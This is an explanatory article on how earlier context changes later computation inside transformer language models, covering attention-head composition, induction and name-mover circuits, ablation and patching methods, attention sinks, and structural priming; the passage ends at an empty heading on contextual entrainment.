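# How earlier context changes later computation inside transformers

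## What does it mean for earlier text to change a model's later computation?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most current language models are transformers. Training sets the model's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that define its calculations, and in ordinary use these stay the same for every text. The model uses them to compute activations, intermediate numbers that depend on the particular text. So if an instruction near the start of a prompt changes what the model does pages later, it must do so entirely through the activations.

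Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, use a small example. A prompt lists three facts about one-way links: the link from A to B is present, the link from B to C is present, and the link from A to C is absent. One of two questions follows. The first is whether the links from A to B and from B to C are both present, so that they form a path, and the answer is true. The second is whether the direct link from A to C is present, and the answer is false. The two cases have the same facts and model weights but different questions.

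### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each token position then carries its own running vector, called the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities.

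Attention heads move information between positions. There are many of them: Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, has 672. At position $i$, with residual vector $x_i$, a head computes a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j = x_j W_K$ and a value $v_j = x_j W_V$. In a form equivalent to the one that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the rest is

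$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O ,$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors, often 64 or 128. The query works like a search term and the key like a label on each position. The value is the content that the head copies where the two match. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0 after scaling, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A different query that reversed the scores would reverse the weights, and the same head would then copy mostly from the third position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head looks (the job of $W_Q$ and $W_K$) is separable from what it copies (the job of $W_V$ and $W_O$).

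Both sums stop at $i$, so no position can read from a later one. In the links example, the facts come before the question, so the activations at the facts' positions are identical under the two questions at every layer. The question can affect computation only at its own tokens and later ones, by changing what those positions read from the facts and how they process it. If the question came first, the activations at the facts' positions could differ too.

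Feedforward layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector $x$ at that position by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix, giving $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$. One can think of each number in the middle (a neuron) as a pattern detector that adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly its pattern is present. The downstream effect of adding a given vector at an early layer can depend on what else the stream contains, because $g$, the softmax, and the normalisation that rescales the stream before each block are all nonlinear. If every step in a transformer were linear, the effect would be the same whatever else the stream contained.

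Researchers describe what happens in these parts in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in activation space that they take to represent a concept. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly they take the concept to be present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts that don't take this form, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. In the induction circuit, for example, attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current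 token and look up what followed it.

### Four claims

"Context changes the computation" is true of every transformer on nearly every input, since activations depend on the text. A pocket calculator also goes through different intermediate digits for different sums, and nobody concludes that its mechanism has changed. The statement only gains content once it specifies what stays fixed, what changes, and what result would count against it. At least four different claims go under this one heading:

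1. A component responds to different information. Under the path question, a head's output varies with the links from A to B and from B to C. Under the direct-link question, the same head's output varies with the link from A to C.
2. A component's importance for the answer changes. Removing the head ruins one answer and leaves the other alone.
3. A component's influence on later components changes. The same small nudge to the head's output moves a later head a lot under one question and hardly at all under the other.
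4. A direction in activation space changes meaning. A direction that stood for "this link is present" under one question stands for something else under the other.

None of these claims implies the others. A head that writes directly to the final logits can strongly affect the answer without influencing any later head. Another head might influence two later heads whose effects on the answer cancel, so removing it would leave the answer unchanged. The first three claims could also all hold without any direction changing its meaning. For example, a direction for "the link from A to C is absent" might be equally active under both questions, with the question determining only whether later heads use it.

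### Four methods

Ablation removes a component's output and measures how much worse the answer gets. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for an output, so the experimenter must substitute something: zeros, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. The choice changes what the experiment measures. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a part that varies with the input. Substituting zeros deletes both, while substituting the average deletes only the varying part. In *Through the Looking Glass*, all three substitutes gave results within seven percentage points of one another when the experiment removed the components needed for a prediction. When it instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with values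 from other inputs.

Ablation also tends to understate a component's contribution, because later components compensate for part of the loss. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3 (Rushing and Nanda, 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). Some heads have little measurable effect until others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking heads by single ablations identified eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small only slightly better than chance (0.60, where 0.5 is guessing). The score rose to 0.94 when the ranking accounted for the removal of the three main heads.

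*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. On this account, some later components always counteract the ablated component in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal also removes the counteraction. In four models judging true and false statements, 68 of the 81 later directions tested fitted this linear pattern. The task is narrow, but if this account is right, the strength of an ablation varies from prompt to prompt, which makes it harder to compare contexts. A head could look more important after one instruction only because its output there is further from the average that replaces it.

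Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an experiment in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts share their language and grammar, the patch isolates whatever concerns the landmark. Patching from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If the answer needs two components together, restoring only one does not restore the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it.

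A patching result holds for the prompts tested and the difference between them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the result can also change with the choice of metric or corrupted prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that a patch can create a state that no ordinary input produces. For example, suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining one coordinate from a point on the edge with the other coordinate from a different edge point can give a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Such states can activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave dormant, so the patch may seem to confirm a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

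The other problem is that a head's influence may depend on what earlier heads do. If patching a head moves the answer by +0.5, it may move it by a different amount when an earlier head has also changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally can't settle this, because it never tests the states in which both heads have changed. They then tested the missing combinations on one connection in a much-studied GPT-2 small circuit. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. This suggests that the effect depended little on the earlier head in that case, though they call the result exploratory.

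A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the link from A to C is present. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and revealed many kinds of information in activations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). High accuracy shows that the information is available at that point in the network, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect the direct link equally well under both questions, although only one answer depends on it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations and asked the model where the disturbance was. A probe could recover the location even when the model's own answer was wrong. A probe can also detect a property that correlates with the intended one. For instance, a probe that seems to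 detect grammatical category may be identifying the word itself (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026).

Steering tests whether changing the residual vector along a direction changes the model's output. The experimenter replaces the residual vector $x$ with $x + \alpha u$, where $u$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For instance, subtracting a multiple of a positive-sentiment direction makes a model produce negative text. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge. Unlike a probe, steering gives causal evidence that the direction can affect behaviour. But ten times the normal maximum is, by definition, outside the range that normal text produces, and Grant and colleagues cite multipliers of up to fifteen in other work. Changing the output at such strengths doesn't establish whether the model relies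 on the direction at ordinary strengths.

### What would test each claim

To find out what a head responds to, Mohapatra and Bassett switch one fact $f$ from absent to present, keep the question and the other facts fixed, and measure the mean squared distance $E_f$ that the head's output moves. The share $E_f / \sum_g E_g$, where the sum is over all three facts, is the fraction of the head's response attributed to $f$. If the shares are the same under both questions, the first claim fails for that head. Attention weights alone would not show what the head responds to, since a head can attend to a fact's position and copy something that stays the same whether the link is present or absent.

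Importance and influence get one formula each:

$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}, \qquad I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta} .$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the alternative, and $m_i^{\text{replace}}$ is the same margin after replacing component $i$'s output with its average. To measure influence, the experimenter shifts component $i$ up and then down by $\delta$ along a chosen direction ($\delta$ is two standard deviations in the experiments) and records the activity $z_j$ of a later component $j$ each time. Because the shift is the same size under both questions, a difference in $I_{ij}$ reflects how the rest of the network transmits the shift. $I_{ij}$ covers every route from $i$ to $j$, including routes through unmeasured components, and holds for the chosen direction and shift size.

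Change of meaning is the hardest of the four to test. The natural experiment is to train a probe under one question, freeze it, and apply it under the other, then steer with the same vector in both settings. If the probe is still accurate and the vector still has the same effect, there is little reason to think the meaning has changed. Failure is harder to interpret. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* found that frozen probes were sensitive to changes in wording and numbering, and cautions that a drop in accuracy does not mean the information is gone.

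The label matters too, which is one reason Lee and colleagues hold that claims about directions are well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. They cite a model that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black from white stones were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" were 99% accurate. An analyst who had labelled the second direction "black" would have seen its meaning flip whenever the turn passed to the other player, although its meaning stayed the same under the label "mine".

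## How can an earlier token change what a later attention head does?

Because the weights are fixed, an earlier token can change what an attention head does only by changing the vectors that the head reads. In the first layer, each vector reflects a single token and perhaps its position. From the second layer on, the vectors also contain information that earlier heads copied from elsewhere in the text. A later head can use this information in its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call query, key and value composition.

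### Query, key and value composition

Suppose a later head is computing at position $i$ and could attend to position $j$. Leaving out normalisation, its score for $j$ before the softmax is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

When an earlier head adds a vector $u$ to the residual stream, the effect on a later head depends on where $u$ is added and on which of the later head's matrices responds to it.

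- In query composition, $u$ lands at position $i$. The score for each $j$ changes by $u\,W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d_h}$, which differs from one $j$ to the next, so the head now looks for something else.
- In key composition, $u$ lands at position $j$. The head looks for the same thing as before, but $j$ matches it better or worse, by $x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} u^{\top}/\sqrt{d_h}$.
- In value composition, $u$ also lands at position $j$, but the value matrix picks it up. The scores stay the same and the head's output gains $a_{ij}\, u\, W_V W_O$, so the head copies something else from the same place.

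Most of what a head writes has little direct effect on most other heads. Each head in GPT-2 small reads the 768-dimensional stream through matrices that project it to 64 dimensions. If those matrices map a vector $u$ in the stream to nearly zero, $u$ has almost no direct effect on that head.

Elhage and colleagues regard value composition as different in kind from query and key composition. Value composition chains two copying steps together. If one head copies from position $k$ to $j$ with weight 0.8, and a later head copies from $j$ to $i$ with weight 0.5, then the content of $k$ reaches $i$ with weight 0.4, much as if a single head had carried it. Query and key composition change the attention pattern itself, which lets a head select positions using information that the tokens alone don't provide.

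### The induction circuit

Take a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and, some sentences later, reaches the word "Aunt" again. A good guess for the next word is "Sally". The induction circuit produces this guess with two heads and one use of key composition:

1. At the first "Sally", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a vector recording that the preceding token was "Aunt". It leaves a record of this kind at every position in the text.
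2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the records, so the best match is the position whose *preceding* token was "Aunt", which is the first "Sally".
3. The induction head copies "Sally" from there and raises its logit.

Without the previous-token head, a query for "Aunt" could match the earlier "Aunt" but not the word after it. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, composition between heads served mainly to find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The induction heads in these models also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. When the current token had not occurred earlier, the same heads attended to the first token of the text and did almost nothing.

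In larger models, attention increases with the length of the match. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured attention in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, on passages from four novels. Positions that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the usual attention for their distance, compared with 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. Induction heads also have a role in few-shot tasks, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples.

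### Turning a head away from a repeated name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small that uses all three kinds of composition. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Both names appear in the text, but the repetition of "John" rules it out.

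To find the heads responsible, they used a variant of activation patching called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence about three unrelated people, but only along the direct route to one chosen later component. Starting from the logits and working backwards, they arrived at 26 heads, which do roughly the following:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write down where it is. Two induction heads supply much the same signal, with the help of previous-token heads (key composition).
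2. At the final "to", four inhibition heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy that signal across (value composition).
3. The signal enters the queries of the name-mover heads, also at the final "to", and lowers their scores for "John" (query composition).
4. The name movers attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output.

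Invented numbers can illustrate the third step. Suppose a mover head scores "John" at 2 and "Mary" at 1, and ignore all other positions. Softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the head copies mostly "John". If an inhibition signal subtracts 3 from John's score, the scores become $-1$ and 1 and the weights become 0.12 and 0.88. The head now copies mostly "Mary", although the way it copies hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the real mover heads copy names in general. When they passed a name through a mover's value and output matrices, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the route from the inhibition heads to the movers' queries, the movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John".

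The signal depended more on the name's position than on the name itself. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with a signal for a different position caused at least 88% of the damage that patching the inhibition heads did, while changing the name but keeping the position caused less than 8%. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split each head's matrices into components that each write along a single direction. They found that one or two components per inhibition head carried most of the signal to the mover head they studied. They then overwrote an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one such direction. Scaling it one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. This is strong evidence that, at least in these templated sentences, the signal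 means something like "skip the first name" rather than "skip John".

The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. But they also found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more or less than it hurt the full model. The largest gap was 3.09 logits, compared with the model's normal preference of 3.56. Removing all the name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The study also left the feedforward layers intact, and the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

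The circuit suggested a way to mislead the model. If the model avoids a name because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it fails.

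### Attention sinks and dormant heads

Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text matches its query. In many heads, most of the attention goes to the first token, whatever it is, and some models also use full stops or other delimiters. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A sink's value vector is usually very small, so a head that attends to a sink adds little to the residual stream.

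A sink can also weaken an earlier head's effect on a later one by taking most of the later head's attention. If the John and Mary example had a first token with a score of 6, that token would take about 98% of the weight, leaving 1.8% for "John" and 0.7% for "Mary". The inhibition signal would then cut John's share to 0.1% and hardly change the output. Without the sink, the same signal moved most of the head's attention from "John" to "Mary".

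Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that many heads are active on some kinds of text and dormant on others. They first trained a one-layer model on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, three of which were "triggers". The token after a trigger repeated the token before it, while the token after any of the other 61 was drawn from fixed probabilities. The model's only head attended to the preceding token at triggers and to the start of the sequence everywhere else. Setting the head's output to zero ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact.

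Guo and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. The clearest case was head 25 in layer 16, which attended mostly to the sink on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but made almost no difference on Wikipedia. This is direct evidence that a head's importance can change with the kind of text. They chose this head because its condition was easy to describe, so the result can't show how many other heads have such a simple condition.

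Attention to the first token is a poor guide to how many heads are idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve measures of inactivity in 14 models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a measure flagged, then checked whether accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original. On average, they could zero 4.6% of heads using first-token attention and 12.2% using the best of the other measures. The most reliable sign of inactivity was a small output relative to other heads in the same layer, which also catches heads that spread their attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors. In one version of OLMo-2, the figures were 1.5% for first-token attention and 19.5% for output size.

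The 12.2% is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of eleven measures for each model, and multiple-choice accuracy could miss changes that matter in longer answers. The choice of measure also affects how much heads seem to change with context. In the same OLMo-2 model, first-token attention identified idle heads mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many in early layers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. When idle heads were identified by output size, the proportion in each layer was similar on both tests. Attention maps alone would therefore have suggested that heads change more between tests than their outputs indicate.

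Some heads also idle completely much more often than others. In Oskin's passages, about 60% of all attention went to sinks, broadly defined to include newlines and the first 64 tokens of each passage. Half of the heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks at fewer than 4% of positions, but a quarter did so at more than 22% of positions. Oskin also redirected some heads' sink attention, spreading it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, this did more harm than zeroing the heads, which fits the view that sinks keep irrelevant material out of the residual stream.

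### How far heads depart from their average behaviour

Between idling and working there are many degrees, and one way to measure them is to ask how well a head's average behaviour predicts its output in a particular text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, built such a prediction from a large sample of web text. For a current token of type $s$, they recorded the average attention $W_{st}$ that a head pays to a token of type $t$ when one is present, and the average value vector $\mu_t$ that it reads there. If each type occurs once in the context, the predicted output and the head's deviation from it are

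$$\hat z = \sum_t \hat A_t\, \mu_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}, \qquad D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat z),$$

where $z$ is the actual output and the sums run over the token types present. The prediction depends on which tokens are in the text but not on their order. A deviation of 0 means that the output points in the predicted direction, and 1 means that it is at right angles to it.

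With $A_t$ for the actual attention and $v_t$ for the actual value, the error splits exactly into two parts:

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\, v_t + \sum_t \hat A_t\, (v_t - \mu_t) .$$

The first part comes from unusual attention, which query and key composition can produce. The second comes from unusual values, where value composition would show up. Adler and colleagues measured both on four kinds of prompt. The table gives the average deviation across all heads, with the shares due to attention and values in brackets (rounding may keep them from adding up exactly).

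| Prompt | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, with a repeated stretch | 0.46 (0.37 + 0.09) | 0.54 (0.39 + 0.15) |
| Five worked examples, then a new case | 0.37 (0.25 + 0.13) | 0.50 (0.29 + 0.21) |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 (0.18 + 0.11) | 0.47 (0.29 + 0.18) |
| Random tokens, no repetition | 0.29 (0.22 + 0.07) | 0.41 (0.33 + 0.08) |

Deviation is highest where the answer depends most on the prompt, but it doesn't measure importance. In GPT-2 small, unrepeated random tokens produced as much deviation as ordinary text, because random text is far from average. Replacing every head's output with its predicted output slightly improved the model's guesses on those tokens but made its guesses on repeated stretches much worse. The average also describes a model much better early in training than after training. In three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters,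 the replacement barely worsened the models' guesses during the first hundred or so training steps. The harm then rose steeply, including over the period when induction heads form.

Adler and colleagues also ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this time averaging each head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction. The top twenty included three induction heads, five name movers or backup movers, and several heads that carry information about position. The previous-token and duplicate-token heads that feed the induction and mover heads ranked near the bottom. They hypothesize that retrieval from context has two stages, in which early heads apply the same local rule everywhere, such as "record the preceding token", and later heads use those records only where something matches.

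This fits the two circuits above, though the scoring exaggerates the contrast. The average predicts a previous-token head badly in any single text, and the errors cancel only when averaged over texts. The head also applies the same rule everywhere, but its output varies with the preceding token.

Oskin examined whether each attention head in Mistral-7B has one job. Excluding attention sinks, Oskin sorted attention into twelve operations according to which tokens received it. These included attending to the previous token, to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one (induction), and to content words at least 65 tokens back. Of the 1,024 heads, one was close to pure, 18 were mixed, and 1,005 were diffuse. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for 23% of its attention. Induction accounted for about 3% of attention overall, while about half of attention went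 to the nearest 64 tokens.

Some of this diffuseness arises because the categories are narrow, with attending 9 to 16 tokens back and attending 17 to 64 back counted as different operations. After merging the twelve operations into four families, Oskin found 191 heads that attended almost entirely to nearby tokens. The shares are also totals over all positions, so they don't show whether a head mixes several operations at every token or switches between them as the text changes. Only switching would be a change of role with context. The census also covers only novels, and it sorts heads by where they attend without ablating them to see which operations matter. Even so, it is a good reason to treat a label like "induction head" as describing what a head does on certain inputs, not everything it does.

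### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Knowing that a head attended to "Sally" doesn't explain why it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method from Anthropic that breaks a single attention score into parts. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a small number of features. If $x_i \approx \sum_a f_a$ at the query position and $x_j \approx \sum_b g_b$ at the key position, then the score becomes a sum over pairs of features,

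$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{a,b} f_a\, W_Q W_K^{\top} g_b^{\top},$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations drew the head to that position. A second calculation estimates how much each head contributed to the effect of one feature on another, by combining its attention weight with what its value and output matrices do to the first feature. This picks out the heads whose scores are worth explaining.

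The "Aunt Sally" example comes from Kamath and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The heads that retrieved "Sally" combined a general preference for names with a more specific match to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The earlier heads that linked "Sally" back to "Aunt" matched a first name with a preceding title, rather than simply attending one token back as in the textbook version of the circuit.

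In another case, an earlier word changed how later heads processed "small". Given the French for "the opposite of 'small' is", the model answers "grand" (big). Features for "opposite" contributed to the queries of the heads that turned "small" into "large". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's predictions shifted to "petit" (small) and its French synonyms.

A one-word change can alter which heads carry information from the same earlier token. Asked to say yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. When they replaced a "yellow"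 feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries, the first set attended less, the second set attended more, and the answer flipped to "No".

The method explains scores better than it explains attention weights. In the John and Mary example, Mary's score is 1 both before and after inhibition, yet her weight rises from 0.27 to 0.88 because a negative term lowers John's score. A list of everything that contributes to Mary's score would be the same in both cases and would miss that term. So far, Kamath and colleagues have to find such terms at other positions by hand. Compensation is a problem here too. In the "Aunt Sally" test, they had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, because other heads began attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

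## Do language models show priming, and which heads carry it?

Priming is a change in how a person handles a word or sentence, caused by something they heard or read shortly before. Structural priming is the form that concerns grammar. For example, English speakers can describe a gift with the double-object form ("the boss gave the dog a bone") or the prepositional form ("the boss gave a bone to the dog"). People who have just heard or read one form are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even when that sentence is about something else. The effect grows with repeated exposure, tends to fade when other material intervenes, and is stronger when the two sentences share a verb. Less common structures tend to prime more strongly, which psycholinguists call the inverse frequency effect.

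*Structural Persistence in Language Models* (Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) describes two explanations for priming in people, which could both be true. One is that a structure stays active in the mind for a short time after use. The other is that people learn a little from every sentence and adjust their expectations. A language model in ordinary use can't learn in this second way, since its weights don't change.

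### Measuring structural priming

Sinclair and colleagues measure priming as a difference between two log-probabilities:

$$\text{PE} = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y) .$$

Here $T_X$ is a target sentence with structure $X$, $P_X$ is a preceding sentence (the prime) with the same structure, and $P_Y$ is a prime with the same content as $P_X$ but a different structure. For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", $P_X$ could be "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and $P_Y$ could be "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". Sentence probabilities in these experiments average around $10^{-18}$. If the target's probability is $3 \times 10^{-18}$ after $P_X$ and $2 \times 10^{-18}$ after $P_Y$, the priming effect is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A positive score means that the target is more probable after the prime that shares its structure.

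Sinclair and colleagues filled in sentence templates to build about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets, covering the two gift forms (prepositional and double object) as well as actives and passives. In the core set, a prime and its target share no nouns or verbs, and the gift sentences also share no articles or prepositions. Of the eleven models tested, only GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL showed priming for all four structures. In GPT-2 large, the target was more probable after the matching prime than after the other prime in 60.5% of cases for actives, 65.4% for prepositional sentences, 72.1% for double objects and 81.0% for passives, where chance is 50%.

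Sinclair and colleagues then varied the test sentences for GPT-2 large. Repeating words between prime and target greatly strengthened priming. For actives and double objects, the largest boost came from repeating only function words, such as articles and prepositions, which seem to matter little for priming in people. The model was also more sensitive to meaning than people are. When the primes were nonsense, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", priming was weaker for passives and double objects and negative for the other two structures.

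Priming was also strongest when the prime came directly before the target. The experimenters tested this by placing the prime among three filler sentences such as "you might come". With the prime furthest away, priming dropped sharply for the gift sentences but stayed fairly high for actives and passives. Increasing the number of matching primes to five raised the effect steadily. However, the comparison was always with a single mismatched prime, so some of the increase may reflect a run of short, similar sentences rather than their shared structure.

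In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) repeated the gift experiment on GPT-2 large and several newer models with about 7 billion parameters. Double-object sentences gained much more from priming than prepositional sentences did. Only 26 to 38% of cases showed priming in both directions.

Part of this imbalance comes from the measure itself. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the priming effect does too. The targets "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" have the same first four words. For any of these words $w$, with the preceding words held fixed,

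$$\text{PE}_{\text{prep}}(w) = \log P(w \mid P_{\text{prep}}) - \log P(w \mid P_{\text{double}}) = -\,\text{PE}_{\text{double}}(w) .$$

If a prepositional prime makes "gave" less likely, it lowers the priming score for the prepositional target and raises the score for the other target, even though neither target's structure has appeared yet. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only from the fifth word, the correlation between the two scores in the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. Priming was most balanced late in the sentence, at "to" in the prepositional target and at the last "the" in the other.

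In a regression across all the models, shared words, including prepositions and articles, were the strongest predictors of priming. Primes also had more effect when they were surprising or used a verb in its less common form. This is the inverse frequency effect, which a mechanism that merely repeated recent material wouldn't obviously produce. The regression left about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

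These studies scored fixed targets, but a model may not write such sentences itself. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) had seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters complete openings such as "The student sent the". All seven produced more of each gift form after a matching prime than after no prime or an ordinary sentence, and on average more than after a prime with the other gift form. The prepositional form gained more in percentage points, while the double-object form gained more relative to its low starting rate. (A rise from 2% to 6% triples the rate but adds fewer points than a rise from 20% to 30%.) Only the relative gain fits the inverse frequency effect. The prepositional counts are unreliable because a classifier labelled the completions, and in a hand-checked sample from three models only 50 to 72% of its prepositional labels were right.

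### What happens inside during structural priming

A priming score shows only that the prime changed the output. The same score could come from heads that carry an abstract sentence pattern forward, or from many small changes in the feedforward layers. The score also can't distinguish a head that reads different information after a prime from a head whose usual output now has more effect.

No published study appears to have traced structural priming to particular attention heads, and Pucci and colleagues leave the internal mechanism to future work. Activation patching could directly test whether a head carries the effect. For example, an experimenter could replace the head's output after a prepositional prime with its output after the double-object prime and measure how much the target's log-probability changes.

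The closest work so far, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026), intervenes on the residual stream. The researchers gave Llama-2-13B several sentences in a row with the same verb and the same gift form, and saved the residual vector at the last sentence's verb. They averaged this vector over ten such runs and added the average at the verb of a different sentence that had no prime. From layer 15 of 40 onwards, the added vector worked like a prime. For all 22 target verbs, vectors from prepositional primes raised the preference for the prepositional form, and vectors from double-object primes lowered it. Vectors from layer 10 often shifted the preference in the same direction regardless of the prime's structure.

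Zhou and colleagues also tested how the prime's verb contributes. Each verb has a bias $b$ between 0 and 1 towards the prepositional form. The researchers found a direction in the saved vectors that tracks this bias. Moving the vectors along it to change $b$ to $1-b$ reversed the relationship between a verb's bias and its vector's effect, and moving them to give all verbs the same bias removed the relationship. This is good causal evidence that later layers use the bias stored in these vectors.

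The vectors reproduce only part of what a real prime does, though. Verbs biased towards the prepositional form pushed the target further towards that form, whereas the inverse frequency effect predicts a smaller push from such verbs. The result also doesn't show which heads are responsible, because many components contribute to the residual vector.

### Contextual entrainment

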